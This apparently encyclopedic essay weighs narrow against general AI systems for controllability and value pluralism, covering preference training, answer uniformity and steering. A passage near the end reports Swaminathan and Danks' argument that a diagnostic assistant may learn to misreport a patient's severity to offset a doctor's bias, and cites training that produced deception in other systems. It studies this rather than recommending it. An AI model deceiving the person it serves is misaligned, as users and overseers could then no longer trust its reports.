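# Narrow and General AI Systems: The Choice Between Them for Safety and Value Pluralism

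## What "narrow" and "general" mean, and the two claims at issue

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ widely in the range of tasks they can do. A chess program only plays chess, while the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT can draft a contract, debug software and explain a blood test. Developers increasingly connect these models to tools for sending messages or running programs. Some researchers, officials and companies think developers should build many task-specific systems instead of a few general ones.

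Advocates of narrow systems give two main reasons for preferring them. The first is that people can more easily control a system that can do only one job. The second is that many separate systems, each with rules set by its users, would leave more room for communities that disagree about how to live. These claims rest on different facts, so one can be false even if the other is true, but they are easy to confuse because both favor narrow systems.

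### Models, systems and scope

A common source for the terms is the International AI Safety Report, a series of evidence reviews that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models or systems that can perform a variety of tasks. Its glossary defines narrow AI as AI that does a single task or a handful of closely related ones, and its examples include chess programs, software that identifies animal species and the ranking of web searches. Many existing models already count as general-purpose AI, which is different from artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that would match or surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks.

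The definitions apply to both models and systems. A model is a trained program that turns inputs into outputs. A system is the model together with its interface, tools, permissions and rules of use. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that connects several models to a chat window, web access and other software. Either the model or the system can be limited. If a company takes a model that can discuss anything and adds filters that pass only questions about tenancy law, the system's scope, meaning the set of tasks and actions that its operators intend and permit, becomes narrow, but the model is as broad as before.

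The tenancy adviser is general-purpose AI under the definitions in two reports, although most people would call it narrow. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) counted a system as general-purpose even if it ran on a specialised model, provided that model descended from a general one. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) kept much the same rule, under which a general-purpose model that developers adapt to a narrower set of tasks is still general-purpose. There is a reason for this rule, because adaptation may leave the unused abilities in place, and removing them is a separate technical problem. But the rule makes "general-purpose" useless for describing what a system is for. It is more practical to define a narrow system by its purpose, as an AI system built to do one task or a few closely related tasks, whatever model it runs on. This definition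 does not cover what the model could do outside those tasks, which has to be considered separately.

A system can also be broad within a single field. Bengio, Clare and colleagues classify models that predict the shapes of proteins as general-purpose, although many people would use them as an example of narrow AI. Their reason is that the same models also help to predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind and design cyclic peptides (short, ring-shaped chains of the units that make up proteins).

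### Four properties behind one word

These borderline cases arise because "narrow" can refer to four properties of a system: the range of data it learned from, the range of things it can do, the range of tasks and actions its operators permit, and how much it acts without human direction. A system can be narrow in one respect and broad in another.

A narrow system can still be highly autonomous, and self-driving cars are the clearest example. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that grew out of a meeting of more than 100 participants, excludes them from its scope as narrow systems. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) graded several systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can change its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Waymo's self-driving car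 scored 2 for generality, because it has mastered only the tasks that driving requires, but 4 for both autonomy and efficacy. ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot without tools, scored 3 for generality but only 2 for both autonomy and efficacy. The grades are the two authors' judgements rather than measurements, but even if they were considerably off, the narrower system would still rank as acting more independently and having more effect on the physical world.

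Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also point out that one underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and environment, so the table below has a separate column for permitted actions. The table also includes training data, which their scheme leaves out, because the data give some indication of what else a model may have learned while learning its task. The entries assume a typical design of each kind.

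| System | Training data | Competence | Permitted tasks and actions | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Narrow: molecular sequences and structures | Several tasks within one science | Narrow: returns predictions | Very low: answers a scientist's query |
| Credit-scoring model | Narrow: records of borrowers and repayments | One task | Narrow: returns a score | Low if a loan officer decides, high if the score alone triggers a refusal |
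| Speech recogniser for one language | Narrow in language, broad in topic | One task | Narrow: returns a transcript | Low: runs unattended but chooses nothing |
| Legal chatbot on a general-purpose model | Very broad | Broad, beneath its filters | Narrow: answers legal questions | Low: replies when a user writes |
| Frontier agent (a leading general-purpose model that chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal) | Very broad | Broad | Broad: browses, writes and runs code, uses accounts | High |

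Only the frontier agent is broad in every column. The legal chatbot matches it in the two columns that describe the model but resembles the credit scorer in the permissions column, so anyone who calls the chatbot "narrow" has to say in which sense. The credit scorer's autonomy depends on the lender, who can give the score to a clerk as advice or use it to decide applications automatically, without changing the model.

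### Value pluralism

The argument about values draws on value pluralism, the view in moral philosophy that there are several real values, that they can conflict, and that no single scale ranks them all. A pluralist thinks that love, knowledge and justice are each good in themselves. The best-known modern defender of this view is Isaiah Berlin. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) defines the opposing view, monism, as the belief that one value, such as happiness, explains the worth of everything else and can be put on a numerical scale.

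Berlin's thesis is about the values themselves, not people's knowledge of them. *The Specification Trap* (2025) takes it to mean that no right weighting of liberty against equality exists, not merely that philosophers have yet to find one. A parole board torn between mercy for a prisoner and justice for the victim may reach a defensible decision, but it will still have given up something of real worth. If that is correct, no utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for better) can represent human values completely. *The Specification Trap* also condemns the usual engineering practice of optimising a weighted sum as an arbitrary suppression of the conflict. That seems too hasty. People have to act under conflicting values all the time, and a community can adopt weights for a certain purpose, and stand ready to revise them, without claiming to have discovered the true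 ones.

Relativism, unlike pluralism, holds that right and wrong depend on each society's own standards, so an outsider has no ground for calling a society's practices mistaken. Writing on AI often blurs the two. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, for example, describes pluralism as recognising that values are "culturally relative". *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) notes that Berlin and his successors consistently rejected relativism. A 1998 Los Angeles Times article recalls that he insisted on a common core of human values beneath the differences, though its writer suspected that pluralism still lets relativism in.

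A pluralist can welcome a village school's AI tutor that ranks piety above ambition and still condemn one that teaches girls to expect no schooling. A relativist has no basis for condemning the second tutor. Relativism also offers little protection against one society imposing its values on another, because a society whose standards favour conquest would be right, by those standards, to conquer.

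*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) distinguishes pluralism from disagreement. Two utilitarians who agree that only happiness counts may still disagree about a tax, and a judge sitting alone may feel the pull of both mercy and justice. For the political argument, disagreement may be enough. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) starts from John Rawls's observation that people hold reasonable but contrasting beliefs about value, and infers that designing AI on a single moral doctrine would impose that doctrine on those who reject it. This argument does not require Berlin to be right. But if he is right that there is no correct ranking of values to find, no future advance in ethics will entitle one group to stop consulting the others.

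### When a system imposes values

Value imposition means subjecting people to a system's value choices that they did not make and cannot readily change or escape. The content of the choices is only part of it. A Quaker congregation might run a chatbot for its members that always counsels pacifism. Its content is strongly partisan, but the members asked for it, can change it at their next meeting, and can use something else. If every bank in a country bought its credit scores from one firm, the scores might look bland, but they would include a decision about whether a year out of work to nurse a parent should count against an applicant, and that decision would affect the applicant at every bank in the country.

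Scale therefore matters because a widely used system both reaches more people and removes alternatives they might have used. The worry about general-purpose models is that a single product serves very different users. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the usual ways of deploying such models tend to reward one coherent pattern of responses, which smooths over the differences between groups. The paper identifies this incentive but leaves open how strong its effect is in any particular product.

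Having a say in a system's rules matters separately from the range of answers it offers. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) distinguishes outcome pluralism, which exists when a system's outputs or settings reflect different outlooks, from procedural pluralism, which exists when people share authority over how to frame the problem, what counts as evidence, and how to revise or appeal the result. A company could achieve a good deal of outcome pluralism by letting users choose among twenty moral outlooks, but there would be no procedural pluralism if the company alone decided which outlooks to offer and could withdraw one overnight.

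### The two claims as arguments

The control claim says that narrowness limits loss of control:

- C1. A system can slip out of its operators' control only if it can do a range of things outside its task, such as making long plans, gaining access to other computers or resisting correction.
- C2. A system with narrow competence cannot do most of these things.
- C3. Narrow systems stay narrow in use: nobody joins them together, adds tools or widens their permissions until they have the missing abilities.
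- C4. Narrow systems do enough useful work that people rely on them in place of general ones.
- C5. Therefore a society that builds narrow systems runs a smaller risk of losing control of its AI.

The imposition claim says that narrowness limits value imposition:

- V1. Every AI system embodies some value choices of the people who build it.
- V2. When one general-purpose model serves many people in many parts of life, one set of choices reaches all of them.
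- V3. A narrow system reaches fewer parts of life, and more groups can afford to build, change or replace one.
- V4. Communities make use of this freedom, and do not all end up with the same supplier.
- V5. Therefore narrow systems subject fewer people to value choices that they neither made nor can readily change or leave.

The arguments use different senses of "narrow". C2 is about competence, so it does not apply to the legal chatbot, which is narrow only in what it is permitted to do. V3 and V4 are mostly about cost and ownership, which depend only partly on how broad a system is.

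The definition of "loss of control" also matters. Bengio, Clare and colleagues define a loss of control scenario as one in which *general-purpose* systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Under this definition, narrow systems could never be involved, so the control claim would be true by definition. The claim is substantive only without the restriction to general-purpose systems. Their glossary also defines passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that human control erodes. Narrow systems could clearly contribute to that, and C1 does not account for it.

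In the national credit score example, the control claim holds but the imposition claim does not. The scoring model cannot make plans or copy itself, and its owner can switch it off at any time. It is narrow in nearly every sense, yet it imposes one set of values on every borrower in the country because V4 has failed.

For the reverse, suppose twenty towns each run a program that buys and sells electricity for local households. Residents vote on the rules, so one town puts poor families first and another clean power, and any household may opt out. Hardly anyone suffers value imposition. But the programs trade in fractions of a second and react to one another, and one evening they drive the regional price to a level no town wanted before any operator can step in. Each program stays within its own scope, but the market links them, which contradicts C3.

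### One intelligence or many

Both claims also assume that a system can be very good at one thing without being good at much else. Whether this is possible for demanding work depends partly on what intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a spectrum between two views. Intelligence realists believe that intelligence is a single universal capacity, measurable across all systems. Pluralists believe that it consists of many capacities, each tied to its context, with no common measure.

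The realist view has a well-known mathematical form, which the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} w_\mu V_\mu^{\pi}$$

Here π is an agent, μ is an environment in the set E of environments considered, V is how well the agent achieves goals in that environment, and w is that environment's weight. The sum Υ is the agent's intelligence. The controversy is all about the weights, because adding skill at Go to skill at nursing makes sense only if the two share a scale. Berlin's followers object to weighted sums of values for the same reason. Pluralism about intelligence and pluralism about values are nevertheless independent, since a person could consistently believe in one intelligence and many values.

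Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate the dispute with desert ants, which find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. This method suits a featureless plain but would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks work better. Pluralists conclude that no navigator is best overall, since each is suited to a particular environment. Realists reply that the ant and the forest animal are both approximating a solution to the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that this shared problem exists only in the observer's mind. More data would not obviously settle the disagreement, which also arises over AI. When larger models improve at many tasks at once, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see better pattern matching on many separate tests.

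On a realist view, a system able to do original biology may need a general capacity that would serve it equally well in law or persuasion, in which case a strong specialist would be a generalist restricted to one job. Pluralists find strong specialists more plausible and tend to favour building them, but the pluralists in this account also worry less about superintelligence and more about harms in particular domains, such as bias in criminal justice. The control claim is urgent on the realist view, in which general ability grows until nobody can contain it, but feasible on the pluralist one. It therefore needs a view in between, in which abilities are connected enough for general systems to be dangerous and separate enough for specialists to be strong. Oldenburg and colleagues allow for intermediate positions, and some evidence fits one. AlphaGo, which beat the world's leading Go player in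 2016, could only play Go, so great strength in one domain is possible where the rules are fixed and a win is easy to recognise. Legal advice and drug discovery are less clearly defined, and how much general ability they require is still disputed.

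## How a general-purpose model can impose one set of values, and how it can be made plural

The imposition claim depends on step V2: when one general-purpose model serves many people, one set of value choices reaches all of them. Some of those choices come from the text the model learns from. Developers add others later in training, when they adjust the model to produce more of the kinds of answers that human judges liked. The mathematics of this adjustment shows how it can erase disagreement among the judges.

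### From many raters to one score

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or preference training. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, divide it into three steps:

1. Developers train a language model on examples of good answers. The result is the starting model.
2. The starting model writes pairs of answers to the same prompt, such as "I would suggest coffee" and "I would suggest tea" for someone who wants a drink. Human raters pick the better answer in each pair. A second model, the reward model, learns to give every answer a numerical score that predicts the raters' choices.
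3. Developers train the language model to write answers with high scores, and penalise it for moving too far from the starting model.

The second step normally uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

Here r is the score. If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split among raters, and if A scores 2 points higher, it predicts that 88% will choose A. Each answer gets a single score, regardless of who is rating it. A 60 to 40 split can occur because 60% of raters always choose A and the rest always choose B, or because every rater chooses A 60% of the time, and the reward model learns the same scores in both cases.

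For the third step, developers look for the policy π (the probabilities with which the model gives each possible answer) that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for distance from the starting model, π_ref. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The weight β sets how much the distance matters. The best policy under this rule has a simple form:

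$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

So the trained model's odds of giving A instead of B are the starting odds multiplied by e^(score gap/β). A small β magnifies the gap.

### How a 60–40 split becomes 98–2

Suppose a user asks whether a grown daughter should take in her frail father or find him a good care home. Of 100 raters, 60 prefer answer A, which recommends taking him in, and 40 prefer answer B, which recommends the home. The reward model reproduces that split if it scores A above B by ln(60/40) = 0.405. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the odds of A become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The trained model then recommends taking the father in about 98% of the time, though 40 of the 100 raters preferred the home.

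The same formula gives very different results under other settings:

| Penalty weight β | Share of A if the starting model gives A 50% of the time | Share of A if the starting model gives A 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 94% |

The example assumes that the reward model has learned the split exactly, that training reaches the theoretical optimum, and that there are only two possible answers. In practice, none of these assumptions quite holds. Xiao and colleagues treat a weight of 0.1 as an extreme case, and they note that reward models often overfit their data, in which case a weight other than 1 may partly correct the scores. Developers also stop training early, which leaves the model short of the optimum. The 98% figure therefore illustrates a tendency and is not an estimate for any actual product. The example also doesn't specify who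 the raters were, and other groups may not share the 60% preference of a hired team.

Researchers disagree about which part of the procedure is responsible. Xiao and colleagues blame the penalty, because it ties the trained model to a starting model not yet fitted to human preferences. In their experiments with two small models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, the starting model's preference between two answers was very often close to 0% or 100%. The bottom row of the table suggests a different cause, since A wins heavily there from either starting point. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward one answer to the first term, which rewards the highest average score, and describes the penalty as only counteracting that pressure. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling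 Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, add that a better training algorithm will not help, because the objective itself specifies the concentrated result. These accounts are compatible, because a weak penalty lets the leading answer take over, while a strong one preserves whatever lean the starting model had.

Developers can also avoid losing the minority answer. Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with a term that rewards the model for spreading its answers, which in theory reproduces the reward model's split exactly. Their first version produced nonsense, so they applied the new term only to answers that the starting model already found plausible. The gap between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's then fell by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. GX-Chen and colleagues rescaled the scores and report more varied answers from language models. Training in the usual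 way is therefore a choice, and perhaps a reasonable one, since customers may prefer an assistant that gives consistent advice.

### One score and many rankings

When there are more than two answers, a single score can favor one that isn't the majority's first choice. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) explains that standard preference training works like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. If two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins even though three of the five people like blue best.

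*Jackpot!* presents this as counterintuitive, but somebody worried about a majority imposing its values might well prefer the Borda result, since red is nobody's last choice and blue is the last choice of two. The problem arises in the third training step, which turns a narrow winner into the answer nearly everybody gets. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failures to expect from this arrangement: a large group's strong preference is diluted, rare but important preferences vanish, and raters who understand the rule can vote strategically.

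The raw data also don't record how strongly each rater holds a preference. A rater who slightly prefers the recipe with bacon and a rater whose religion forbids pork each contribute one choice. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that pairwise choices carry too little information to perfectly maximise the average benefit across a varied population, even if every rater behaves as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes.

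### How uniform the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) present the largest measurement of uniformity. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as a request for a motto or a product description. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that allow a good deal of randomness. They report 25 of the models in detail. They used software to turn every answer into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, then scored the similarity of pairs of answers, with 1 as the maximum.

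In 79% of cases, a single model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. The average was 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, and both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. If these results carry over to moral questions, a user who dislikes the values of one company's model may find much the same values in another's.

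To give context for a score of 0.8, Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they call this a reference for the scale and not a proper baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a stricter comparison from the original answers. They looked at pairs that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above roughly 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8, depending on the method of sorting ideas. In the original study, 61% of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8 in a test with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is about two to three times as many, so answering the same question accounts for much of the similarity but not all of it.

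Neither team compared the models with people. In the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors for time involved a river. People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody has measured how often a random group would do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with people but abandoned it because they suspected that most of the paid participants had used a chatbot.

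In another part of the Hivemind study, more relevant to values, 25 people rated each of 750 answers. Reward models, the kind of model that guides preference training, gave scores that matched the average human rating less well when raters disagreed about an answer. Some of that drop would appear with any scoring method, because correlations shrink when the items have similar average ratings. Still, reward models seem to be poorer guides when people disagree, which is when a pluralist would want care.

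### Whose opinions the answers express

Models' uniform answers do not seem to draw evenly on humanity's views. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) summarises several earlier studies as finding that language models often lean towards male, white, American, liberal and wealthy perspectives. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Shibani Santurkar and others that models often assign more than 99% probability to the dominant opinion in a survey question.

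*Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis (Johnson, 2026), tested this more carefully by comparing the probabilities that PaLM, a model Google released in 2022, gave to each survey answer with the spread of answers that people in different countries gave to the World Values Survey. On whether one would object to homosexual neighbours, PaLM was closest to Russia and Vietnam and furthest from the Netherlands, which does not fit the idea that models hold Californian values. Its answers about religion also changed depending on whether the question asked how "important" or how "unimportant" religion was. A claim that a model has a particular country's values therefore needs to hold across several wordings of the question. Because PaLM is an older model, these results give little idea of where the models of late 2026 lean.

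### When everyone uses the same model

A model can also impose values on people who never talk to it. This can happen under algorithmic monoculture, where many institutions rely on the same model, or on models so alike that they make the same mistakes.

Suppose five employers each reject 30% of the same 10,000 applicants. If their decisions were independent, all five would reject about 24 people. If they all use one screening model with the same settings, all five reject 3,000. Each employer is no stricter than before and may be just as accurate, but an applicant whom the model marks down for a gap in her career can now be rejected by all of them. The 'true difference would be smaller because real employers look for some of the same qualities, so their decisions are never fully independent. Sorensen and colleagues cite work by Rishi Bommasani and others for the view that monocultures make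 outcomes less fair when many decision makers share them.

As with the national credit score, this harm depends more on market share than on breadth, and a narrow screening model also has value choices built into its labels and thresholds. But a general-purpose model can be used across many fields. If an employer, a landlord and an insurer all build on the same model, a quirk in how it interprets a person's history could affect their access to work, housing and health cover. The similarity between rival models makes this more worrying, though the Hivemind results concern written answers, and models that write alike may not reject the same applicants.

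### Three ways for one model to be plural

A general model need not express only one set of values. A model that has learned from the writings of Catholics, Marxists and Stoics can presumably answer from any of their perspectives. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a single model could be plural, and the care-home question illustrates how they differ.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political views the public finds acceptable.) It would tell the daughter why many people think she should take her father in, why many others would choose the home, and perhaps what a paid carer could change. A steerable model answers from a perspective that somebody specifies, so a user who asks for Confucian advice gets an answer based on filial duty. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer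 as often as a chosen population does. If 60% of Canadians favoured taking the father in, the model would give that answer 60% of the time.

| Kind of pluralism | How to measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Overton: presents the range of reasonable answers | Survey people, group their answers, keep those with enough support, and check how many of them the response covers | Somebody must decide what is reasonable, and a bad choice gives fringe views false weight |
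| Steerable: follows a stated value or perspective | Have people, or a reward model trained on that value, judge whether the answer really follows from it | Somebody must decide which perspectives to allow, and broad labels invite stereotypes |
| Distributional: matches a population's answers | Compare the model's probabilities with survey results, using a measure such as the KL divergence | Somebody must choose the population, and common but harmful views appear often |

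Matching a distribution would fix the problem in the 60–40 example, and it suits a researcher who wants to test a questionnaire on simulated respondents. It does little for the daughter, who would get one confident answer, chosen at random, and never learn that there was another. She would be better served by seeing the full range of answers, or by getting an answer steered by values she has chosen. Sorensen and colleagues also report evidence, partly from their own experiments, that standard preference training may reduce distributional pluralism.

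Some methods aim at all three kinds of pluralism at once. In Modular Pluralism, a design Shangbin Feng and colleagues proposed in 2024, a general model works with smaller, narrow models, each trained on the writing of one community. To present a range of views, the general model combines comments from each of the smaller models. To steer toward a particular perspective, it relies on the community model that best fits the request. To match a population, the system blends the different models' probabilities. A community that felt misrepresented could in principle retrain its own model without changing the rest.

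*VISPA* (2026) seeks pluralism within a single model. It selects values that bear on the question, then shifts the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to an answer, toward those values. The shift reduces the quality of the output. In one comparison, the default way of calculating the shift had a repetition rate of 17.3% and a gibberish rate of 0.7%, while an alternative nearly eliminated repetition but raised the gibberish rate to 6.8%.

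Users can also get some variety by rewording their request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the request for a metaphor, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, so the answers may not have contained many new ones.

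### How well steering works

Steering is the most tested method, partly because products depend on it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalisation as steering towards a single user's perspective.

Models differ greatly in how far prompts can shift the values they express. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) tested 32 values from four theories, including psychological lists of basic values and philosophical lists of rights and duties. Each prompt specified how strongly the model should hold a value, from "strongly values" to "strongly rejects", and the researchers scored how strongly the answer expressed it on a scale from −10 to 10. Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini-2.5 and GLM-4 moved a long way in both directions. Phi-4 and Claude-4 moved little, especially when prompted to reject a value. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*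 (2026) used prompts that favoured either government power or individual rights, in English, Romanian and Chinese. Gemma 3 27B followed them readily in all three languages, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 resisted in some languages and not in others. The same model may therefore be easier or harder to steer for a community that writes in Romanian than for one that writes in English. Newer models have replaced most of these, so the rankings are out of date, but the large differences suggest that steerability depends on how developers train a model and does not come automatically with generality.

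Both studies measured how far a model moves, and moving is easier than arriving. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which compares the steered model with independent evidence about the group it is supposed to represent:

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_{s=g}, P_H^g)$$

P₀ is the distribution of the model's answers by default, P_{s=g} is the distribution when it is told to answer as group g, and P_H is the distribution of answers from real members of that group. D is any measure of the distance between two distributions. Steering has helped only if Δ is positive.

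Suppose 70% of farmers in a region oppose a new reservoir. Without steering, 50% of the model's answers oppose it, and when the model is told to answer as a local farmer, 95% do. Its answers have moved 45 points in the right direction, so by the usual measure it is highly steerable. But they were 20 points from the farmers' views before and are 25 points away now, so Δ is −5 points. The steered answers exaggerate the farmers' opposition and leave out most of those who don't oppose the reservoir. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* adds that good steering should still work when the instruction is reworded and should not change answers to questions on which the group does not differ from others.

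A model could score well on some common tests by giving the caricature. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses one benchmark in which a model must say whether a stated value supports or opposes an action, and another, with about 91,000 question-group pairs, in which it must pick the majority answer of a demographic group. On a reservoir question scored the second way, a model that always gave the farmers' majority view would get full marks. Its answer would leave out the 30% who want the reservoir, just as the 40% were left out in the care-home example, this time within a smaller group.

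### Who sets the limits

Even if a model could be steered perfectly, its developer would still have to decide which values it may be steered toward. Sorensen and colleagues want models to follow many perspectives "within an acceptable range" and give hate speech as something a developer might exclude. This decision is awkward because the same steerability score can count for or against a model. *VALUEFLOW* found that the most steerable models could be pushed to reject benevolence, and the human-rights study describes a large response to steering as susceptibility to manipulation. A dissident might welcome Claude's resistance to steering as a safeguard, while an official who sincerely believes in strong government might see it as an imposition.

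Whether a limit of this kind imposes values depends on whether users can readily change or leave it, since the developer chose it and they did not. A ban on praising genocide probably troubles almost nobody. Limits that matter more are likely to be less visible, such as a health assistant that will discuss fasting for weight loss but keeps discouraging a devout user from fasting for Lent. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, warns that a system meant to help people flourish becomes paternalistic if it contains hidden beliefs about the good life. The paper contrasts "consented guidance", which the user has authorised, with "technocratic imposition". Steering can produce consented guidance, but only if the user knows that the setting exists.

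Schaeffer and colleagues note that a provider can increase variety by default, rewriting prompts behind the scenes so that users need do nothing. This is convenient, but it lets the provider decide which kind of variety users get. Steering can thus produce outcome pluralism (a range of outlooks) without procedural pluralism (shared authority over them), which advocates of community-governed systems hope to provide.

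### When a personal assistant compensates for its user

Suppose a developer gave up nearly all of these limits and adapted the system to each person. Swaminathan and Danks (2024), in *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation*, argue that such a system may learn to deceive the person it adapts to. In their example, a doctor works with a diagnostic program whose training rewards accurate diagnoses by the pair. The doctor also wants accuracy, but she enjoys unusual surgery and tends to overestimate how sick patients are.

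Suppose a patient's true severity is 6 on a scale of 10, surgery is appropriate from 7, and the doctor habitually adds 2 to whatever the program reports. An accurate report of 6 leads her to 8 and an unnecessary operation, while a report of 4 leads her to the correct 6. A system that learns from the pair's results will therefore come to report 4, without anyone having programmed it to misreport. More generally, whenever a person departs from the best behaviour for the shared goal and a different output would compensate, the system's best policy is no longer the one that would suit an ideal partner.

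The argument applies only when success is measured by something other than the user's satisfaction. If an assistant helps someone write love poems and its training rewards only that person's satisfaction, it has nothing to compensate for. Swaminathan and Danks consider whether the program could learn the doctor's real goals and serve those, but reply that such learning is always partial and noisy, so it would reduce the compensation but probably not end it. Serving those goals would also be wrong in this case, because the patient has an interest in not undergoing surgery for the doctor's enjoyment.

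They therefore think that compensation is sometimes permissible, and give five conditions that would together be sufficient. There must be good evidence that the user's values harm someone, and the person harmed would reasonably consent to the compensation. The shared goal must be achievable and carry much more moral weight than the user's. The system must compensate no more than necessary and keep the side effects small. Consent is the hardest condition to establish, because asking for it may reveal the compensation to the user. If the doctor finds out, she may stop trusting the program altogether. If she only notices that fewer of her patients seem to need surgery, she may start adding 3, and the program will learn to subtract 3.

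Swaminathan and Danks base this argument on incentives and did not observe the behavior in a deployed assistant. Their supporting cases are Cicero, a program that lied to its allies in the board game Diplomacy, and a simulated robot hand that learned to look as if it had grasped a ball. These cases show that training can produce deception, but neither system was adapting to the values of the person it served. The argument also depends on how developers score the program that reports to the doctor. If they scored it on whether its report was accurate, and ignored what the doctor did with the report, reporting 4 would be an error and training would discourage it.

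A diagnostic program is a narrow system. A village clinic that trained its own triage tool on the outcomes of its nurses' decisions would create the same incentive as a large company that adapts one general model to a million users. But the clinic could check its tool more easily, by comparing the tool's reports with the patients' records.

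## How a narrow system carries its developers' values

A program that predicts who will fall ill or break the law gets its values from decisions that developers and their customers make while designing it. Many of these decisions look purely technical, but they help determine who gets help, who gets punished and which mistakes matter most. This is true even though the program produces no opinions and developers usually don't give it preference training, the step that adjusts a chatbot towards answers its raters liked. Step V1 of the imposition claim, that every AI system embodies some value choices of its builders, therefore holds for narrow systems too.

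### Six decisions in one prediction system

Suppose a school district wants software that estimates each pupil's chance of dropping out. The software will learn from the records of past pupils and then give every current pupil a number between 0 and 1. The district and its supplier face six decisions, roughly in this order:

1. Which task to automate. The district could use the estimates to find pupils who need a mentor, or to pick pupils for transfer to a separate school. The software would be the same, but a high score would help a pupil in one case and might harm them in the other.
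2. What to predict. The software needs a definition of dropping out that matches something in the records, such as leaving before 18, failing two exams or missing 30 days in a year. If the district picks absences, a girl who often stays home to look after her brother will score higher than a boy who attends every day and learns nothing.
3. Whose labels count. A label is the recorded outcome that the software learns to predict, and somebody had to record it. If a past pupil's file says he "left voluntarily", that is the school's account. He may remember the head teacher telling him to go.
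4. How to weigh errors. The software will raise false alarms about pupils who would have stayed, and it will miss some who leave. The district has to decide how many needless mentors are worth one pupil who stays.
5. Where to put the threshold. Pupils above a certain score get a mentor and pupils below it don't, so somebody has to choose the score.
6. Who can appeal. A pupil may or may not be able to learn their score, correct a mistake in the data, or find an official with the authority to overrule the result.

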